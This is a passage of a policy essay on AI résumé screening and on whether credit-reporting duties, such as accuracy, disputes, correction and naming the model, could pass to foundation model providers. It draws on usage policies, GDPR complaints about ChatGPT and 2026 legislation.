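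They distinguish variety in how evaluators work from variety in who gets opportunities, and argue that only the second matters in itself. A single algorithm that accepted 99% of people and rejected a different 1% each year would pass their test, while ten different algorithms that all chose the same small group would fail it.

Their theory doesn't say how severe a bottleneck must be before someone should intervene. It also sometimes treats opportunities as easier to create than they are. Where the number of jobs is fixed, the case for pluralism is that rejections should be spread around, so that people rejected for one job have a real chance at the next.

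### Several evaluators

A hospital could have three models rate every applicant and use the middle rating, as mortgage lenders do with credit scores. This would protect Ruth if one model gave her résumé an oddly low rating. But if every hospital used the same three models, she would again get the same result everywhere. She would have separate chances only if different hospitals used different models, or if each hospital interviewed some people whom only one model rated highly.

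The best argument for using different evaluators is that no single model's quirk could then shut anyone out of a whole profession. But if one model is clearly better than the rest, a hospital that has to use another will choose worse nurses. Two equally good applicants may also get different results because they applied to different hospitals, although that was true of human recruiters too. The protection is also limited, because rival language models often make the same mistakes.

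### A lottery near the pass mark

Suppose a hospital shortlists 20 of 200 applicants, but its software cannot reliably tell the people it ranks 11th to 40th apart. The hospital could take the top ten and draw lots among the next thirty for the other ten places. If ten hospitals shortlist this way using the same software, and it always ranks an applicant named Ruth 30th, she would miss every shortlist without the lottery. If each hospital makes its own draw, her chance of missing all ten falls to (2/3)^10, or under 2%.

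Jain and colleagues argue that the employer loses nothing from such a lottery if it stays within the range where the predictions are uncertain. This is right if the ranking within that range is worthless. If the people in 11th to 20th place are slightly better than those ranked below them, the hospital loses a little quality each time. Those people can also now expect to make only three or four of the ten shortlists, when they would otherwise have made all ten.

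A lottery treats equal applicants unequally, but so does a strict cut-off that separates the 20th applicant from the 21st because of a meaningless difference. A more serious problem is that a lottery makes outcomes less predictable. A rejected applicant learns nothing about what to improve, and a hospital could blame the lottery for a discriminatory rejection unless it had to keep a record of every draw.

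A lottery near the pass mark doesn't help someone whom the software always ranks 150th. To reach her, the hospital would have to give everyone some chance, which would reduce accuracy more. The hospital would also learn whether its software underrates people like her.

### A second route through a person

A human reviewer can consider what the software missed or weighed badly. If every vendor's model marks Ruth down for the gap in her career, she could explain to a reviewer that she was caring for her father. Jain and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which the application form lets people flag such circumstances before the software rejects them.

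A guaranteed review would take more staff time than the review Colorado requires, which businesses must offer only where it is commercially reasonable. If 180 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, one vacancy would require 30 hours of reviewers' time. The hospital could review a random sample of those who ask, but then no applicant would be guaranteed a review.

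Human reviewers also have their own prejudices, and two of them may disagree about the same nurse. If reviewers see the software's rating first, they may go along with it, and then the review won't help Ruth. If they don't see it first, their decisions will be more independent but less consistent. Confident, well-informed applicants are the most likely to ask for a review, so the right to one may least help those who have been rejected most often.

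### Limits on a vendor's share

Bommasani and colleagues note that in May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used the hiring company HireVue. A law could stop any vendor from screening more than, say, 30% of the vacancies in an occupation. A regulator could enforce this limit without understanding anyone's software, and a disastrous mistake by one vendor would leave most vacancies in the occupation unaffected.

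But market share does not show how many separate verdicts Ruth can get, because four vendors that each hold a quarter of the market could all send her résumé to the same foundation model. A limit would also make some employers give up the tool they think is best, and it could penalise a vendor for improving its product.

Existing competition law is unlikely to fill the gap, because it does not normally forbid a company from winning a large market share by selling a better product. Jain and colleagues see a precedent in lawsuits alleging that landlords used RealPage's rent-setting software to fix prices. But those suits are about businesses coordinating what they charge, and employers who buy the same screening software may not have coordinated at all.

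A regulator could instead look at results and intervene only where the same people fail everywhere. Jain and colleagues want the EEOC to collect data on those results. Because the EEOC is pulling back from disparate-impact cases, a state would probably have to act first.

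## Which duties could pass to foundation model providers

If several screening vendors use the same foundation model and it misreads Ruth's résumé, she may have to get each vendor to correct the mistake. The company that trained the model might be able to fix it once for all of them. Whether that company could take on any of a credit bureau's duties depends first on how it supplies the model.

### Three ways to supply a model

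A foundation model provider can sell its own screening product, which makes it the vendor as well. It can run a general-purpose model on its own computers and charge other companies for access, as in the example of the hospital's shortlist. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's answers, for anyone to download and run. One company may do all three with related models.

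No court seems to have decided whether a foundation model provider is a consumer reporting agency, so the following analysis relies on cases about other companies.

A provider with its own screening product is in much the same position as Eightfold. It would struggle to deny the intent that *Zabriskie* requires, so its best defence would also be that it only supplies software. A judge heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026, and about a month later Epstein Becker Green knew of no ruling. In its brief, quoted by MLex, Eightfold argues that the Act regulates agencies "regardless of the technology they use". That is true, but it also means a company doing a credit bureau's work with a language model would have a credit bureau's duties.

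Selling access to a hosted model is in some ways like providing a service, because the provider runs the evaluation on its own network and continues to process data and maintain the model after the sale. But the vendor obtains the résumé, and the two companies share the decision about how to interpret unclear information, such as a career gap. The vendor can specify how to treat the gap in its instructions to the model. If it doesn't, the result depends on how the provider trained the model.

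The main obstacle to treating this provider as an agency is that a company selling the same model to novelists and accountants does not obviously intend to furnish reports on nurses. Supplying the hospital through another company would not exempt it, though, since a company that sells criminal records to a background-check company can also be an agency.

A provider that publishes weights most resembles the seller in the FTC staff's 1997 advice, who had no further contact with the information after selling the program. If the weights are free, the provider may not meet the condition that an agency works for fees or dues. A vendor that runs the weights and sells ratings could still be an agency. But if a hospital downloads the model and ranks its own applicants, it reports only to itself, and nobody involved is an agency. Ten hospitals could use the same weights and all reject Ruth for the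 same reason, and the FCRA would not apply to any of the ratings.

### What each duty would achieve

A legislature could impose duties on providers regardless of how courts interpret the present Act. But a duty is useless if the provider does not hold what the duty covers, such as a file or a decision, or cannot do anything about it. Some duties that a provider could perform would also do nothing about linked rejections, which share a cause but come from different organisations. The table applies these tests to a provider that sells access to a hosted model.

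| Duty | Does the provider hold what it acts on? | Can the provider perform it? | Would it reduce linked rejections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy procedures | The model, but no standing record on the applicant | Yes, by testing how well the model reads applications | Yes, where several products share a misreading |
| File access | At most some stored requests | Only if it can find a person's data | Hardly |
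| Disputes | The model, but not the full case unless the vendor sends it | Yes, with the vendor's help and the same model version | Only if the dispute leads to a wider fix |
| Correction for all users | Yes, the weights | Often for a recurring error, rarely for one person | Yes, probably more than any other duty |
| Adverse action notices | No, it does not know about the decision | No, but it can require customers to name the model | Indirectly, by revealing a common cause |
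| Expiry | No dated entries, except in web pages it retrieves | Only for those pages | Very little |
| Mandated error study | The model, but not what happened to applicants | In part, by keeping old versions and letting researchers test them | Indirectly, by showing where the problem is |
| Permissible purpose and certification | Its customers' identities, but often not their uses | Yes | Indirectly, because other duties depend on it |

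A provider with its own screening product could perform nearly all of these duties, but the rejection notice has to come from the employer. A provider that publishes weights could do much less. It could test the model before release and publish a corrected version, but it could not find out who was using the old version or make anyone install the new one.

Expiry, the duty to delete entries after a set time, is the easiest to rule out, because the model's weights contain no entry for Ruth's career gap that could be deleted. The closest equivalent is when the provider retires an old model. Everyone then gets a fresh assessment, but the new model may have learned to score the same résumés low.

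The provider would help an error study most by keeping each version of the model available for as long as researchers or applicants might need it.

### Who may buy a report, and for what

Section 1681b of the U.S. Code lists the permissible purposes for which an agency may supply a report. They include credit, insurance, employment and anything the person has authorised in writing. As an example of what the list excludes, the CFPB cites a 1996 ruling that agencies generally cannot supply consumer reports for targeted marketing.

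To enforce these limits, section 1681e(a) requires an agency to make its customers identify themselves, certify why they want reports and promise to use them for nothing else. The agency must make a reasonable effort to verify a new customer's identity and stated purpose. It must refuse to supply a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the customer will use it for an unlisted purpose.

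Employers have to certify more than this. Before an agency sends the hospital a report on Ruth, the hospital must certify that it is following the Act's rules on notice and permission, and that it will not use the report to break equal-opportunity laws. The certificate gives the agency a reason to cut off a customer who breaks these promises, though it doesn't prove that the hospital will keep them.

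A foundation model provider could similarly ask each company opening an account whether it will use the model to judge people for jobs, homes or credit. Companies that answered yes would accept extra conditions, such as keeping a copy of each evaluation. A regulator could then ask the provider which screening products use its model. Some customers would lie or forget, as some of a credit bureau's customers surely do, but a vendor that advertises résumé screening could hardly deny this use.

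OpenAI used to have a check of this kind. The change log in its *Usage policies* (2026) shows that developers had to have their applications reviewed and approved until October 2022, and had to register them until 9 November 2022. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations, using automated and manual methods. Companies still need its prior approval to give others direct access to its models, but not to build a model into a product, so a typical screening vendor would not need approval.

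### The providers' own rules

Providers restrict automated decisions about people through their usage policies, which customers accept in their contracts. OpenAI's current policy, in effect since 20 November 2026, forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing and credit.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has more detailed rules. The tracking site ConductAtlas dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The rules cover "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", ranking rental applications, and producing credit scores for lending decisions. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation.

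Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains", including employment, housing and finance. "Supervision" may not require a human to review each case. Google can also make exceptions if it thinks the public benefits substantially outweigh the harms.

If the hospital's software runs on one of Anthropic's models, the policy is hard to reconcile with the way many employers would want to use a ranking. Suppose 200 nurses apply and the recruiter reads only the top twenty applications. The other 180 also lose the job because of the model's ranking, so a qualified person should have reviewed their rankings too. At three minutes each, that would take nine hours, and the hospital probably bought the software to avoid that work.

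But a vendor might avoid the requirement, because the policy exempts summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation. The vendor could have the model summarise each résumé and then score the summaries with its own formula. If the model's summary omitted Ruth's four years in intensive care, she would still get a low score.

OpenAI's policy is ambiguous in a different way. It separately bans evaluating individuals based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Read literally, this might forbid a vendor from using the model to rate Ruth's attitude or conscientiousness, even if a recruiter reviews the result.

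These rules can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from "making automated decisions about the employability of individuals" and from automating decisions about housing and eligibility for financial products. By 2025 the company allowed such uses with safeguards. An update that year said the safeguards applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing, not in dealings between businesses, which might have exempted a vendor that sells ratings to hospitals. The current version applies to anyone who uses the company's products to make recommendations in these areas.

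Little is known about enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic say they monitor for violations and can cut off a customer. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers. But none of the policies reports how often the provider has acted against a customer over hiring, housing or credit. Providers would also have trouble detecting a missing human review through monitoring, since they see the vendor's request but not what the recruiter does with the answer.

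Ruth probably can't enforce these promises herself, because they are part of a contract between two companies, whereas under the FCRA she could sue the hospital or the agency. A usage policy also gives her no way to find out which provider's rules apply. Anthropic, for example, tells customers that they "do not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used".

The policies may also affect whether a provider counts as an agency. Thomson Reuters won its case partly because it forbade customers to use its search platform for decisions that the FCRA covers. A provider that allows candidate ranking under certain conditions cannot make that argument, and an applicant's lawyer could cite its policy as evidence that it expected its model to rate job applicants. This evidence would not settle the case, because expecting a use is different from having it as a purpose. But the legal risk gives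 providers an unfortunate reason to ban hiring uses on paper instead of setting conditions that would protect applicants.

### Attempts to correct ChatGPT

Europeans have already tried to make a provider correct what its model says about them. The GDPR gives people a right to see their personal data and have errors corrected, whether or not the company holding the data resembles a credit bureau. Several complaints about ChatGPT show how hard it is to apply these rights to a language model.

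The privacy group noyb filed the first of its complaints in April 2024 with Austria's data protection authority, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the man's name, but that would block everything about him. The man also asked what data OpenAI held on him and did not get a full answer.

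The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided it could not handle the case alone. By January 2025 the case had reached Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees OpenAI because the company's main European base is there. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025.

The second complaint concerned a much worse mistake. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. All this was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. The complaint, described in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), asked Norway's authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and train the model further so that it would stop producing such results.

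By then ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, because OpenAI had enabled it to search the web when asked about a person. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that this had improved accuracy. The Irish regulator took over this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

The GDPR's right to correction may not even cover such a story. In the October 2026 commentary *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether everything a model invents about an identifiable person is personal data. Anything that is not personal data may fall outside the right.

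One complaint, which noyb did not bring, has ended. A person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used for training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that it had no index linking its training data to particular people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, and found no instance of this person's, but it could not find everything that concerned them. It offered to filter their verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

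The regulator then asked the person to reply if they were not satisfied, and treated the dispute as settled when it heard nothing. In their last recorded message, the person had said they were still dissatisfied. Many people in the FTC's credit report study also dropped their disputes without changing their minds.

Regulators have otherwise produced few lasting decisions. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over its legal basis for training, its lack of transparency, a data breach and missing age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The fine was then the only final decision any European authority had made about ChatGPT's launch period. Poland had also been investigating a complaint about invented biographical details. In May, Newman (2025) reported in *OpenAI's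 ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* that a decision was close, but none had appeared before the Rome ruling.

Pressure without a final decision has sometimes worked better. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training. These changes gave people more control over their data but no reliable way to correct a false statement.

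### What a provider can change

The quickest remedy is a filter that stops the model from producing certain answers. This might satisfy Holmen, who mainly wants the model to stop calling him a murderer, but it could seriously harm a job applicant. If a provider blocked every answer about Ruth Johnson, the hospital's software would get no rating for her and might leave her off the list. The filter could also block other people called Ruth Johnson, just as a background-check company can attribute one Ruth Johnson's conviction to another.

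A provider can also change what the model reads before it answers. If ChatGPT bases an answer about Holmen on web pages, correcting a page can correct the answer. Similarly, a vendor sends a résumé with each request and can send a corrected one. These texts are the closest things to an entry in a credit file, because someone can point to a passage and show that it is wrong.

However, web search makes the provider more like a credit bureau. A model that only reads Ruth's résumé uses what the vendor sends. If the model also searches for her name, the provider helps to gather information about her, which is a reason to treat it as an agency. The search may also find a newspaper report about another Ruth Johnson, or about an arrest so old that a credit bureau could no longer report it. A provider that adds search to its model should therefore have stronger duties to match names and dates, at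 least when customers use the model to judge people.

The last option is to change the weights. A provider can train the model further to discourage a false answer, as noyb asked, but noyb argues that Holmen could not be sure the story was gone unless OpenAI retrained the whole model. For the person in the Netherlands, OpenAI offered to leave data out of future training, which does not change the present model. That would not necessarily have helped Holmen either, because the model seems to have invented the murders instead of learning them from a document. When a model invents a fact, the provider has no source to question, whereas a credit bureau can ask a furnisher where a false debt came from.

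Most applicants will never have Holmen's problem, because the model has no information about them. A false statement about Ruth is more likely to come from the model misreading her résumé or adding something to it. The vendor can correct the resulting evaluation without changing the model's weights if it has kept the request and the answer. A duty to handle individual disputes should therefore normally start with the vendor.

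### A wrong fact and a low opinion

If the model overlooks Ruth's four years in intensive care, everyone can agree on the correction, even if they disagree about how much it should raise her score.

Suppose the model gets every fact right and rates her 5 out of 10, but she thinks she deserves an 8. One head nurse might agree with her while another prefers the model's rating, and the right rating may differ between a children's ward and an emergency department. If the provider raised the ratings of people who complained, it would reward persistence and push others down the list. If it trained the model to give her kind of experience more weight, it would change the ratings of thousands of people who had not complained, some for the worse.

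A provider should therefore not have a duty to correct individual judgements, but it could have a duty to test for patterns in them. For example, Bone and colleagues found bias against older applicants in models from most of the companies they studied. Nobody can say what rating a particular 58-year-old ought to have, but the provider can test whether ratings change with an applicant's apparent age. If they do, discrimination law gives a reason to reduce the difference, while an individual's disagreement with a rating gives no comparable reason to change it.

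Some patterns will have no such standard. A model might consistently prefer nurses who describe their work in numbers to those who describe it in stories. This could exclude some good nurses from every hospital that uses the model, but a hospital might reasonably like the preference. The provider could publish its findings and let customers choose, though that would reduce linked rejections only if customers chose differently from one another.

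### One fix for every customer

The duty to correct recurring errors would gain most from moving to the provider. Suppose a model often overlooks jobs that a résumé lists in a side column, and this affects 1% of applicants. If twenty vendors use the model and each screens 50,000 people a year, the error affects 500 people at each vendor and 10,000 in all. If 2% of them discover it and complain, each vendor gets ten complaints, which it may treat as unrelated accidents. If the vendors passed these on, the provider would see 200 complaints about the same error. Fixing the model could help all 10,000 people, while handling the complaints one by one would help only the 200 who complained.

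A screening vendor could pass disputes on to its supplier, as the FCRA requires resellers to do. It would first check whether its own software had lost the side column while converting the résumé to text. If not, it would send the model provider the text, the instructions it gave the model and the model's answer, with Ruth's name removed. The provider would have to investigate and report what it found.

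In this arrangement the provider is closer to a furnisher than to a bureau, because it supplies something that the vendor builds into its ratings and has to look into problems that the vendor reports. If vendors reduce complaints to a code, as bureaus have done with credit disputes, the provider will learn too little to find the cause. A provider that only confirms that its model gave the answer has not checked whether the answer was right, just as a debt collector who confirms that some Ruth Johnson owes $9,000 has not checked whether she is the person disputing the debt.

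Fixing a model is also riskier than fixing a file. Deleting a false debt from Ruth's file doesn't change anyone else's, but training a model further to read side columns better may change how it rates people whose résumés have none. Vendors would have to test the new version before using it. Some would delay switching, so the provider would need to tell them what the error was and when it would withdraw the old version. Hospitals that had downloaded the weights might never hear about the problem.

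The duty of accuracy would work in much the same way. A provider could take thousands of résumés whose contents it knows, ask the model to extract the facts, and count how many it misses or invents. It should report the results separately for groups such as people who trained abroad or had long breaks from work. A low average can hide a high error rate in a small group, as it can for people with common surnames. The vendor would still have to test the finished product, since its own instructions could introduce errors that the provider's tests would not reveal. The FTC took the same view in the AppFolio case, which involved a company that bought records from someone else.

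### Naming the model

The hospital has to send the adverse action notice, because it is the only company in the chain that knows it has rejected Ruth. But the provider could require its customers to name the model in the notice. If ten hospitals used ten different vendors, Ruth couldn't identify a common cause from the vendors' names, but if all ten notices named the same model and version, she could ask whether it had misread her résumé each time.

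Most applicants would not know what to do with a model's name and version number, but a lawyer or regulator who collected many notices could use them to find out which models were behind an unusual number of complaints. Rejections involving the same model would not prove that it made the same mistake each time, because the vendors might have given it different instructions, and Ruth might have faced stronger competition.

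Credit law has long required lenders to name the bureau whose report contributed to a refusal, and lenders still compete. Providers might object that vendors regard their choice of model as a trade secret, but this is a weak reason to withhold it. Anthropic's rule that customers need not name its model is therefore worth reversing for decisions about jobs, homes and credit.

### The case against duties on providers

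The provider of a general-purpose model often doesn't know anyone is using it to judge people, and it seems unfair to hold the provider responsible for a use it didn't know about. This is a good reason not to apply the FCRA as it stands to every hosted model. Certification would largely solve the problem for vendors, because the duties would begin when a customer declared the use or the provider had good reason to suspect it. It would not cover a recruiter who pastes a few résumés into a chatbot, but the recruiter's employer would still be responsible for the decision.

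Privacy is a more serious difficulty. To show Ruth everything a model had said about her, the provider would have to identify her in requests from many unrelated companies and link those requests. It would then have a file on her that does not exist now, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. OpenAI's lack of an index of people frustrates anyone who wants their own data, but it also protects people who don't want to be easy to find.

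The duties that need a personal file should stay with the vendor, which already has Ruth's application. The provider needs only the model version, its test results and error reports with no names in them. Nobody could then follow Ruth across vendors unless she consented to a study that did so, but that limit seems acceptable for routine dispute handling.

Duties could also strengthen the largest providers. Suppose the tests and records cost $2 million a year whatever the provider's size. A provider with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while one with $20 million would spend 10%. If small providers left the market, more vendors would have to use the same few models, and the rules might increase the linked rejections they were meant to reduce.

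A threshold would help, as it does for the CFPB's examinations of credit bureaus. But revenue is a poor measure of the danger, because a small company's model could screen most of the nurses in a state. A better threshold would be based on how many people a model helps to judge each year, a number that certified customers could report. Regulators could also supply a common set of test résumés so that providers would not have to create their own. Large providers would still have some advantage, and the FCRA has never exempted small agencies from its main duties.

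Finally, deployers and vendors may be better placed than providers to prevent mistakes. The hospital knows what the job requires and can interview Ruth, and the vendor decides what to ask the model. This argument is right about notices, human review, the choice of criteria and most individual disputes. But a hospital that finds a flaw in the model can protect only its own applicants, and it has little reason to tell its competitors. The law doesn't have to make one company responsible for everything. Credit bureau law now divides the duties among agencies, furnishers and users.

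Dividing responsibility may lead each company to send applicants to the next, as happened when the Workday plaintiffs asked for data. To prevent this, a law could let Ruth bring every complaint to the vendor and require the vendor to answer her within a fixed time, whatever the provider does.

### The laws and bills of 2026

Epstein Becker Green surveyed the year's new American rules on AI in hiring in about September 2026, and most of them concern employers and screening products. A Connecticut law passed in May will require some employers, from October 2027, to tell applicants the trade name of the technology they use. A trade name would identify the vendor's product but not necessarily the model it runs on. Illinois proposed rules that would have made employers name both the product and its developer, but withdrew them in June.

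The federal proposal in the survey would put duties on companies that train models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply to developers that have trained a frontier model (one of the most advanced) and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to disclose information, submit to outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Epstein Becker Green's description mentions no right for applicants to dispute a rating and no duty for developers to correct an error for all their customers. The survey mainly covers employment law, so another bill may go further.

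The draft would also bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI in employment. Of the credit bureau duties, a state could probably require a provider to ask what its customers use a model for, or to let them name the provider to applicants. If the state ordered the provider to retrain a model that misreads résumés, the provider could argue that this was regulating development.
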